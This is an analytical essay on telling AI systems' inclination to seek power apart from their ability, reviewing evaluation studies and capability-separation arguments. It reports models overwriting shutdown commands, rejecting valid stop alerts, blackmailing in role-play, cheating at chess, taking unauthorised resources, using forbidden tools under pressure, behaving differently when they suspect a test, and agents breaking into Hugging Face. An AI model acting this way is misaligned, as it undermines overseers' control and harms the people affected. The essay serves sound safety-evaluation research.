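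## Measuring disposition separately from ability

Suppose the company retrains its purchasing system and wants to know whether the new version is still inclined to raise its own spending limit. Counting attempted break-ins over many runs is a better test than counting successful ones, because a low number of successes could mean, as with Systems A and B, that the system rarely tries or that it usually fails. The number of attempts can still mislead the company. The system may make none because it never finds the approvals software, or many because the test leaves it no other way to do its job.

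Voudouris and colleagues argue that two common kinds of test, benchmarks and red-teaming, don't measure dispositions. A benchmark gives an average score over a fixed set of tasks, and that average depends on the mix of situations, which its designers may have chosen for convenience. Red-teamers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, so their results can't distinguish a system that misbehaves only under contrived provocation from one that misbehaves regularly.

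A better test would have four features:

- an ordinary alternative, so that the system can do its job, or at least report that it can't, without breaking a rule
- no instruction to misbehave, since a system that raises its limit when told to may only be following orders
- incentives that vary while the rest of the situation stays the same
- a check that the system could carry out the forbidden act, since otherwise its good behaviour may only be incompetence

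### What went wrong in earlier tests

Many well-known experiments lacked at least one of these features. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and begged for an orange. Most of the researchers had collected impressive anecdotes without working out how often such signs would occur by chance.

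Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has made similar mistakes. People often cite GPT-4 for deceiving a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser. A study of models cheating at chess defined hacking to include unexpected moves, but these might just have been bad moves, in which case the study would be treating a lack of ability as evidence of a motive. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

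Researchers disagree about what tests of shutdown resistance show. In one experiment, models received a series of maths problems and then, partway through, a request to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command. They had instructions both to finish the problems and to shut down, so they may have been unclear about which mattered more rather than trying to preserve themselves. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with telling a model to recommend dessert A but also that dessert B is better. Nobody would worry if it went back and forth between the two. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda indicating that ambiguity and the exact wording of the prompt can explain much of the resistance.

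Ambiguity may not fully explain why models interfered with shutdown, because they sometimes overwrote the command even after explicit instructions not to. But their motive is still unclear. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a model might interfere with shutdown because it tends to preserve itself, or because it tends to interfere with any process that people have set up. An evaluator could tell these apart by comparing how often the model interferes when doing so would change what happens to it with how often it interferes when doing so wouldn't.

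Many experiments also ask a model to play a role in a story, as in the blackmail scenario. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being disposed to violence offstage. That scenario also ruled out ordinary ways of reaching the goal. As with the model that played a rogue AI, the comparison to an actor is less reassuring when the model has real tools. But a high rate of blackmail in a dramatic story is weak evidence of how often the same model would blackmail someone in real work.

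### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their test to avoid these problems. An AI agent works at a computer terminal on one of seven routine tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because the team's budget is too small. The agent can adjust the service and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent could tamper with the controls that will shut down a machine, or leave hidden notes for its future sessions. The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it from the files and tools. Software then checks the state of the computer to determine whether the agent took the shortcut, so the main result doesn't depend on guessing the agent's intentions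 from what it wrote.

The researchers ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, 1,680 runs in total. After two manual adjustments, they counted 86 runs (5.1%) in which the agent took the shortcut. One of the eight versions put the agent under observation. The table shows how the other changes affected the rate.

| Change | Compared with | Effect in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
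| The official procedure can't succeed | Ordinary version | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | Ordinary version | +6.2 |
| The rule against the shortcut is vague | Ordinary version | +4.8 |
| The task is described as critical | Ordinary version | 0.0 |
| Existential language is added | Critical version | −0.5 |
| The shortcut no longer helps with the task | Permitted version | −7.6 |

The agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs of the ordinary version and in 37 of 210 runs when the official procedure couldn't succeed. Blocking the procedure lowers N, the value of staying within the rules in the earlier formula, because an honest agent then has to report failure.

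Even when the rules allowed the shortcut, the agents almost never took it unless it helped with the task. When it did help, they took it in about 8% of runs. The difference suggests that they were responding to an incentive rather than taking shortcuts at random or whenever they had permission.

The overall rate averages over large differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17% of runs and together account for two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. A lack of ability probably doesn't explain why those two never did. When the official procedure failed in the budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred the missing 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Using the transfer tool takes little skill. Getting around the block does take skill in some tasks, though,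 and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that their blocked version changes both the skill required and the incentives.

GLM-5.1 took resources without authorisation, which fits the definition of power-seeking. But it took exactly what the task required, and an agent that valued resources more generally might have taken extra. A review of all 86 cases also suggests a narrow motive. In 83, the agent seemed to be trying to complete its task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official procedure first. In 69, it had opened a document that set out the relevant rule, though it may not have understood it.

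A small follow-up with the Gemini models suggests that a company could make such shortcuts less common without retraining. When the official procedure was blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the block.

### Lending a model an ability it lacks

A model that can't carry out a dangerous act may still be inclined to attempt it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests for this inclination by giving a model two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, and telling it that either will complete its task. The harmful tool might represent a cyberattack, copying the model to new computers, or work on biological or chemical weapons. The model only has to call the tool, so it doesn't need to know how to do any of these things. The instructions forbid using the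 harmful tool and explain the damage it would cause.

The safe tool then fails every time, with a message that the model isn't at fault. Meanwhile, the model receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Depending on the run, the senders might mention a deadline, threaten to replace the model, or offer it more influence in the organisation. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point.

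Under full pressure, the average score was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. Without pressure, most safety-trained models scored low, such as o3 at about 2.2%, but the small model Qwen 3 8B scored about 57.8%. Sehwag and colleagues emphasise that models often chose the harmful tools even though they couldn't have carried out the acts unaided. A test of ability alone would have made these models look safe. They also found that a model's general ability was only weakly related to its score.

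These scores are much higher than the 5.1% in *Instrumental Choices*, partly because the safe option never works. The method of counting matters too. A model with full pressure goes through 13 stages, including the initial one without pressure, and a single use of the harmful tool counts against it. If it had an independent 5% chance of using the tool at each stage, its score would be

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

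or slightly more than the average that Sehwag and colleagues report. In fact, misuse often began as soon as the pressure did, so the chance wasn't constant. But a run with full pressure can also last 13 times as long as one without it. To find out how much the pressure itself contributes, we would need runs of the same length with neutral messages.

Giving tools less alarming names also raised o4-mini's score across the benchmark from 15.8% to 59.3%. For example, "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode", with the same function and warnings. When asked, models almost always said that the harmful tools were unsafe, so they seem to have known about the danger without always acting on that knowledge. Much of their good behaviour may therefore have been a response to threatening words rather than to the consequences of using the tools.

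### Clean records and false alarms

The opposite mistake is to treat a model's confusion as an inclination to seek power. In the *SysAdmin* study, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar looked for actions that went beyond what a task required. For example, an agent that has to create an account with read-only access to some log files might also give itself full control of the machine. They ran seven models under four conditions, totaling 2,800 tasks. A language model acting as judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, as power-seeking. Human reviewers upheld 40 of these, which lowers the rate to about 1.4%.

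The conditions differed in whether the prompt threatened to terminate the model for poor performance and whether it warned that people would check for shortcuts. The judge flagged 14 tasks (2.00%) when the prompt included neither, and 7 (1.00%) when it included only the threat. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the threat made power-seeking more common.

To check that the judge would recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, go beyond its assigned tasks and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can detect blatant power-seeking, but it might still miss subtler cases. The runs also showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do the kinds of things the judge was meant to flag, but did not show whether the other six models could.

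Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest corrected rate in the ordinary tests, at 5.56%. Some of this was confusion, as the model could see a list of upcoming tasks and took it as permission to start on them, guessing what they involved from their names. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of zero, but it usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition. Its zero rate may partly reflect this lack of persistence, so it would be worth retesting if an update made it more persistent.

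Azarm and colleagues also told the model to abandon its task partway through a session, using a security alert with the correct code. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. These rates were much higher than the study's power-seeking scores, which left out this behaviour. The study classed it as resistance to goal modification, although its own definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

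Claude said it thought an attacker had stolen the code. The alert had arrived as an ordinary user message, so Claude's suspicion wasn't absurd, and a company would want a model to ignore impostors. The refusal may have come from a mistaken belief about who sent the alert rather than from any wish to stay in control. An evaluator could test this by sending the alert through a channel the model has good reason to trust. If the model still refused, its explanation would be less convincing.

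### Which features of a situation matter

Because results depend heavily on a test's design, Järviniemi and colleagues study how behaviour changes with the situation rather than relying on a single rate. They built 11 environments in which a model can act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features of these environments independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

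Six of the features are strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that plans how to achieve its goals. They include whether the model has a goal, whether that goal conflicts with what people want, whether someone is threatening to replace the model, and whether the forbidden act would work. The other six include instructions to behave well, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material.

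For each combination of features, they estimate the odds of misbehaviour, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for the model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. A feature multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the baseline. For example, if a threat doubles the odds, a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs will do so in about 2%, and one that misbehaves in 33% will do so in about 50%. This makes it easier to compare models whose overall rates differ, even when ability causes the difference.

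To find out how much of the behaviour the strategic features explain, Järviniemi and colleagues compare how well different versions of the formula fit the data. Let A be the improvement from including only the strategic features, B the improvement from including only the others, and C the improvement from including all 12. The strategic share is

(A + C − B) / 2C

The strategic share is the average of what the strategic features explain by themselves and what they add to the other features, as a fraction of what all the features explain together. It came to slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%. If models misbehaved only through careful planning, we would expect the date and the irrelevant material to matter very little and the strategic share to be higher. But some non-strategic features, such as an instruction to behave well, could reasonably influence a planner too,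 so it is hard to say what share to expect.

The study found no general trend with capability, apart from some evidence that more capable models respond more to conflicts between their goals and people's. This doesn't necessarily mean that models become more ambitious as they become more capable. Some of the largest effects came from Claude 4.5 models in an environment where a user asks for an email opposing a purchase. When there was a conflict, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have been a sensible response to a tense situation.

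Whether the forbidden act would work had only a small effect on the models' behavior, which is some evidence that they weren't strongly driven by consequences. But in *Instrumental Choices*, agents nearly stopped taking a permitted shortcut once it no longer helped. The results may be compatible, because agents there could see a concrete tool that would solve their immediate problem. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that their hints about whether an act would work were often subtle, and that they don't know whether the models noticed them.

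The researchers typically saw no misbehaviour in their first environments, so they changed the environments until some appeared. This created a problem called circular analysis. Suppose an evaluator writes twenty stories in which the company threatens to replace its purchasing system, and keeps the one with the most break-ins. She then removes the threat from that story, and the number of break-ins falls. Almost any change to the story would probably have lowered the number, because she chose it partly for happening to produce an unusually high one. The fall therefore doesn't show that the system was protecting itself.

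To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, not only on the combinations most likely to cause trouble. They also registered their research questions in advance. These steps make their comparisons between features more trustworthy, but they still adjusted the environments to produce misbehaviour, so the results may not carry over to everyday work.

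### Models that recognise a test

A purchasing system that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over, or it might misbehave because it thinks the situation is a game. In either case, its behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to its disposition at work.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the available text of their 1,680 runs for signs that an agent suspected a test, and found 11 clear cases. In ten of them, the agent didn't take the shortcut. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro took it anyway. Explicit suspicion was therefore too rare to have much effect on the overall rate of shortcut-taking, but the researchers can't tell how often agents suspected a test without writing it down.

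Järviniemi and colleagues had more trouble with this because the Claude 4.5 models often remarked that they might be in a test, which makes their results hard to interpret. Conflicts between a model's goals and people's goals made such remarks more likely, but at most doubled the odds. This is a problem for any test that varies incentives, because a stronger temptation may also look more like a test. If the purchasing system behaves well under very strong temptation, it may be resisting or it may have guessed that someone is watching.

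Summerfield and colleagues think that some claims about test awareness are exaggerated. Showing that a model can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations doesn't show that it knows when it is being tested itself. They compare this to a program that can tell indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. This is a fair objection to the word "know", but a model that behaves differently in situations that resemble tests could still mislead an evaluator, whether or not it knows anything about its own situation.

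### Predicting behaviour from both

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* improved its predictions by measuring mild traits as well as abilities. The improvement relies on the fact that more ability generally makes success more likely, whereas a trait can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500, so on average both will do worse than a model in between, which will choose the 50% chance of $30.

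The probability of success on such a task is

P = k × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

θ is the strength of the trait, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The number a sets how sharply success falls off outside this range, and k scales the curve so that its highest point is 1. If u is very large, the trait can never be too strong and the formula reduces to a standard one for ability.

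The researchers then tried to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In one experiment, predictions based on the abilities each question required scored an average of 0.673 for models with neutral prompts, and adding information about four traits raised the average to 0.693. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding traits raised the score by 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark that wasn't used to build it. When the predictor was built using questions from all six, the gain was only 0.0015, which could be due to chance.

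These are small gains in predicting success at tasks, not attempts at forbidden acts. A purchasing system that seizes a bigger budget might do its job very well, so a method that predicts only job performance could miss the danger. To test whether measurements of a disposition to seek power are similarly useful, researchers would have to use them to predict attempts at forbidden acts in new situations.

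### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents clearly had the ability to do this, and a containment failure gave them the opportunity, but their motive is less obvious. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done it mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

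If METR is right, the attack is evidence that the agents were ready to break into other people's computers in pursuit of a narrow aim, but weaker evidence that they valued power more generally. Agents preoccupied with scoring might behave much better when nobody scores their work, whereas agents that wanted access for its own sake might break in wherever they could. Testing agents on tasks with and without a hidden scoring system would help to distinguish the two.

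The second case compares two models. In September, The Next Web reported results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its assignment. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

These are rates of completed attacks, which depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds, so they don't establish that Astra is more inclined to attack. Astra must have tried in at least 29.2% of runs. If Sol tried just as often but succeeded in only about a fifth of its attempts, the models could have the same disposition and Astra could be better at attacking. If Sol tried in little more than 6.3% of runs and nearly always succeeded, Astra would be much readier to attack, either because its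 motives are different or because it expects to succeed. Evaluators could narrow this down by also counting failed attempts, and by running both models on a version of the attack easy enough for Sol to complete whenever it tries.

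## How much risk is removed by withholding power-relevant abilities

Suppose the company's tests show that its purchasing system sometimes tries to raise its own spending limit. The company could retrain the system to make it less inclined to try, or it could take away the skills that let it succeed. Taking away the skills is a form of capability separation, and it seems to work even if nobody understands the system's motives. The argument for it has five premises:

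1. A system can gain power only if it has certain abilities.
2. Much useful work doesn't require those abilities.
3. Developers can build systems that do this work and lack the abilities.
4. The systems will still lack the abilities after release, including when they work with other systems.
5. Withholding the abilities won't strengthen the disposition to seek power, or open up other ways of gaining it, by enough to cancel the benefit.

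Therefore, capability separation makes AI much safer and keeps much of its value.

Taking power clearly requires ability, although people might hand power to a system that couldn't have taken it. An AI system could do cancer research with few of the dangerous abilities, but it would need most of them to work as a manager. Whether developers can withhold these abilities, and for how long, depends on the method they use.

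### Building specialists

One method is to build a separate system for each job. Carlsmith points out that specialists are often better at their jobs anyway. A phone contains a torch and a camera, but the best torches and cameras are separate devices. Limited systems are also easier to predict and correct, and they have more reason to cooperate with people because they would struggle to get or keep power any other way. Carlsmith cites a similar idea from a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which many AI services each do a bounded task and together can do what people might otherwise want from a single general agent.

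Generality has advantages too. A factory that redesigns its product may have to replace its specialised robots, and a person with separate assistants for email, travel and scheduling has to coordinate them. Training methods may also favour general systems. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, learned from a broad range of text, and developers then fine-tuned it for particular tasks such as coding. For tasks like designing a railway system, there may be too little data to train a specialist directly.

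A specialist can also be dangerous by itself. Carlsmith's examples include a system that can only hack into computers and copy itself, and one that can only manipulate people but could change the result of an election. A company that wants a safe specialist therefore has to consider which abilities the system has, as well as how many.

### Filtering what a model learns

Developers can also build a general model that lacks some dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They listed suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and searched the training text for them. In the stricter version, they discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents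 from the final stage and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data knew much less about biological threats than a model trained on unfiltered data. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated knowledge.

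The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text about the missing subject, and filtering remained effective for 10,000 training steps. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but it soon stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

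A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a plan.

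Filtering suits this sort of knowledge because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering is less suited to changing a model's propensities. In two earlier studies, researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. The researchers suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

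Filtering training data may not remove some of the abilities that a power-seeking system would need. A developer could remove papers about modifying viruses, and perhaps manuals on breaking into computers. But people bargain, flatter and mislead each other in most novels and much of the news, so a model probably couldn't learn from ordinary writing without also learning how persuasion works.

### Removing the goals instead

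In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They claim that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A narrow specialist is limited in the first, intelligence. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could only answer questions.

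Scientist AI would have a world model and an inference machine. The world model would propose theories to explain what people have observed, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the evidence. The inference machine would then estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true, averaging over the theories. The world model would determine one correct probability for each answer, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader, though a real system would only approximate this.

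Suppose a company asks a Scientist AI how likely a supplier is to go bankrupt within a year, and it answers 12%. The AI may understand well how a purchasing manager could exploit the supplier's weakness, but it doesn't prefer that anyone do so.

The company would still need someone to do the buying. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its answers, as a programmer could with a chatbot. A user could also ask it for help designing a weapon. Bengio and colleagues suggest that another copy of Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, blocking any question or answer that is too likely to cause harm. The guardrail could also check the actions of ordinary AI agents.

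*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that the guardrail couldn't reliably block every harmful prompt to an agent more powerful than itself. It also argues that a guardrail as capable as the agent, which Bengio and colleagues say is necessary, would leave little reason to use the untrusted agent. One reply is that the agent can act, and Scientist AI can't do the agent's job without becoming an agent too. This is reasonable, but it also suggests that many customers will want agents and won't be satisfied with a system that has no goals.

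### A model with three routes

Some invented numbers can help to compare these approaches. Suppose there is a 0.10 probability that the purchasing system is disposed to seek a higher limit, in which case it will try every route it has. It could hack into the approvals software, persuade a finance officer, or forge an approval from a director. These routes succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, independently of each other. The chance that at least one works is

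1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.552

and the risk that the system gains a higher limit is

0.10 × 0.552 = 0.0552

or about 5.5%. The table shows how several changes would affect it.

| Change | Probability of the disposition | Chance that some route works | Risk | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.552 | 0.0552 | – |
| Remove hacking | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.036 | 35% |
| Halve the disposition | 0.05 | 0.552 | 0.0276 | 50% |
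| Do both | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.018 | 67% |
| Remove hacking, but the disposition rises | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.054 | 2% |
| Remove all three routes | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Hacking is the system's best route, but removing it lowers the risk by only about a third, partly because persuasion or forgery would also have worked in 36% of the cases where hacking would have. Removing any one route matters even less when a system has more of them. If it had ten, each with a 0.2 chance of success, removing one would lower the risk by only 3%, and removing five by about 25%.

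The later removals therefore reduce risk the most. In the original example, removing forgery first lowers the risk by 1.1 percentage points, from 5.5% to 4.4%. Removing it last, after hacking and persuasion, lowers the risk by 2 points, from 2% to zero. A company that removes half of a system's dangerous abilities may get much less than half of the possible reduction in risk.

Removing an ability that every route to power requires would be more efficient. If the system couldn't plan more than one step ahead, for instance, it might fail at hacking, persuasion and forgery. But it would also manage purchasing poorly, because that job requires planning too.

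Several of the model's assumptions could be wrong. A system that the company would catch after one failed attempt might try only its best route. Removing hacking would then lower the risk from 3% to 2%, a similar proportional reduction. A system that weighs its chances might also try less often once its best route is gone. If the probability that it tries fell from 0.10 to 0.06, the risk would be about 2.2%, a reduction of 61%, which is larger than the table shows.

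Removing the skills could also reduce the risk by less. Suppose the system used its programming skills to fill large orders as well as to hack. Without them it fills fewer orders, so the developers train it further, rewarding it for filling them. A higher limit helps with large orders, so this training might make the system more inclined to seek one. If the probability of the disposition rises to 0.15, the risk is 5.4%, almost the same as before the skills were removed. Above about 0.153, the company would have been safer leaving the hacking skills in place.

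The extra training might make the system more persuasive too. If its chance of persuading the finance officer rose from 0.2 to 0.35, the risk would be

0.15 × (1 − 0.65 × 0.8) = 0.072

which is higher than the original 0.0552. Whether real training would have such a large effect is an open question. A company could check by testing the system's disposition again after the extra training, and not only confirming that it can no longer hack.

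### Why the risk has no ability share

Withholding abilities need not reduce risk in proportion to the share of risk attributed to them. Even if 40% of the danger were attributed to the purchasing system's skills and 60% to its goals and training, removing the skills could remove more than 40% of the danger.

The table shows why this is wrong. Removing every route brings the risk to zero whatever the system's motives, and removing the disposition does the same whatever its abilities. By this reasoning, each would account for 100% of the risk, for a total of 200%. Ability and disposition don't contribute separate shares of the risk, just as length and width don't contribute separate shares of a field's area.

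In one respect, the truth is closer to the opposite. Let d be the probability of the disposition. Removing hacking lowers the risk by

d × (0.552 − 0.36) = 0.192d

Withholding the ability reduces the risk by about 1.9 percentage points when d is 0.10, but by only 0.19 points when d is 0.01. Taking away an ability therefore prevents more harm when a system is more likely to have bad motives. Believing that the danger comes mainly from motives is not, by itself, a reason to dismiss capability separation.

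Goals and training still matter because they determine how much risk remains and whether removing an ability changes the disposition. The percentage reduction doesn't show how much risk remains. Removing hacking lowers the risk by 35% whether d is 0.10 or 0.01, but the remaining risk is 3.6% if d is 0.10 and 0.36% if d is 0.01. A company deciding whether to use the system should therefore consider the remaining risk rather than the reduction.

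### Abilities that return and systems that combine

A system may regain an ability that its developers removed. Carlsmith notes that this is easier to prevent if the system's weights stay fixed. But customers may want a system that remembers past events and learns on the job, and it could be hard to predict what such a system will learn. A system could also get the ability from outside, as the models in *Deep Ignorance* did when given the right passage. If the company gives its purchasing system access to a coding assistant, the system may be able to hack again without learning anything.

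If the hacking route has a 50% chance of coming back, the average risk is about 4.6%, halfway between 3.6% and 5.5%. The risk reduction then falls from 35% to 17%.

One reply is that developers can make abilities hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suspect that finding good data would be a serious obstacle to restoring dangerous knowledge. A company that keeps control of its model can also restore knowledge selectively, by letting the model search a restricted database only when it is working for trusted users. These measures would help most against outsiders with limited resources, and less against developers who restore an ability because their customers want it.

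Specialised systems can also combine their abilities. Suppose the company replaces its purchasing system with three specialists, one of which can hack, another persuade and the third forge approvals. If each independently has a 0.10 probability of seeking a higher limit, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.068

which is higher than the 5.5% for the general system. Each specialist still has a route, and there are now three systems that might have bad motives.

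Splitting up the abilities helps more when a plan requires several of them at once. Suppose that taking control of the whole firm requires hacking, persuasion and forgery, that each system has a 10% chance of being disposed to try, and that a general system that tried would succeed 30% of the time. The risk from the general system is 3%. Three specialists could do it only if all of them were disposed to, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%, if their motives are independent. Even if they coordinated perfectly and matched the general system's 30% success rate, the risk would be 0.03%.

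But their motives may not be independent. If the company made all three specialists from the same base model, they might all have the disposition or all lack it. The probability that all three had it could then be as high as 0.10, and the company would be relying on the specialists finding it difficult to coordinate. Bengio and colleagues think collusion may come naturally to copies of the same system, because they share goals. They also warn that narrow agents with complementary skills might collude.

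The company could make this harder by using different base models and limiting what the specialists can tell each other. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a general system without goals to write training examples for a narrow one, in a subject that requires no skill at persuasion or hacking. They think the safest narrow system would have no goals either.

These precautions may conflict with the company's aims, since it may deliberately connect its specialists to buy components, which requires forecasts, negotiation and working software. The connected specialists could then act like a general agent without colluding, as the parts of Carlsmith's automated chief executive would.

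### The pressure to build more capable systems

A developer that withholds useful abilities may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, far more than anyone has invested. O'Brien and colleagues note that models anyone can download tend to trail the leading closed models by six to twelve months, so an ability that one company withholds may soon be available elsewhere. Systems without goals face a further difficulty because, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), most proposals for systems that are safe by design either avoid neural networks or depart considerably from the way developers build the best current models.

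Carlsmith thinks the main question for any strategy based on limited ability is whether it can lead to one that works for more capable systems. Developers might, for example, use limited systems to research better ways of controlling the motives of stronger ones. He warns that if the limited systems don't find an adequate plan, developers might build slightly more capable systems and ask again, until they reach or pass the limits of what they can control.

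In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith says developers can probably get a large amount of useful intellectual work from systems that don't plan coherently, lack strategic awareness or look only a short way ahead. If he is right, developers could withhold those properties and still have much to sell. Withholding them might be worthwhile even if competition eventually ended the practice, because it would give researchers more time to work on the systems' motives.

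### Showing that a system can't, or that it won't

A developer that wants to release a system may have to show that it is safe enough. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four types of argument that it could use:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without anyone monitoring it.
- **Control:** it couldn't cause one given the precautions around it.
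- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves well.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

They expected developers to rely on these roughly in this order as systems became more powerful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, which would stop working once systems crossed dangerous thresholds. It also warned that methods for supporting the other arguments were not yet well established.

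To argue that the purchasing system can't gain control of the budget, evaluators would first list the ways it might do so. They would then design harmless tasks it would have to master before it could use any of those strategies, and train it to do them. If it still failed at the tasks after good training, that would be strong evidence that it lacked the ability to gain control. The evaluators would also need to argue that they hadn't missed an important strategy, and that the system wouldn't gain the ability while in use.

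It is harder to show that a system won't do something than to show that it can't. If the purchasing system makes no attempt in n independent runs, evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate of attempts in such runs is below about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without an attempt, for example, the rate is probably below 0.1%. But this applies only to situations like those in the tests. Clymer and colleagues worry about rare inputs that testers never try and about systems that wait for a good opportunity to misbehave. Evaluators can train a system to do its best at a task, but they have no similar way to make it reveal how it would act if given an opportunity it hasn't yet had.

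The two types of evidence can support each other. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Suppose the company applies this threshold to the risk from its purchasing system. With all three routes open, the probability that the system seeks a higher limit must be below 0.001/0.552, or about 0.18%. Removing hacking raises this maximum to only 0.28%. If the company also reduced the combined chance that the other routes work to 1%, a 10% probability of the disposition would be acceptable.

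A company therefore has to show almost as much about a system's motives after removing one ability, but much less after removing nearly all of them. Carlsmith thinks researchers have focused too much on systems we could trust with any amount of power and on precautions that would work against any motives. A company can also combine moderately good motives with moderately good precautions. For example, it could meet the same threshold if the system had a 1% chance of having the disposition and an attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding.

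### Two decisions about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model to reach it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore could not argue that Astra was safe because it lacked the ability to hack, and needed to rely on other protections.

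OpenAI restricted what users could do with Astra's cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version could help with defensive tasks, such as checking code for security flaws, but not with creating attacks. Trusted users would eventually get wider access.

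These restrictions are based on Astra's abilities, and would make sense even if its motives were perfect, because a malicious user could exploit its skill. But they leave the skill in the model, so OpenAI was closer to making a control argument than an inability argument.

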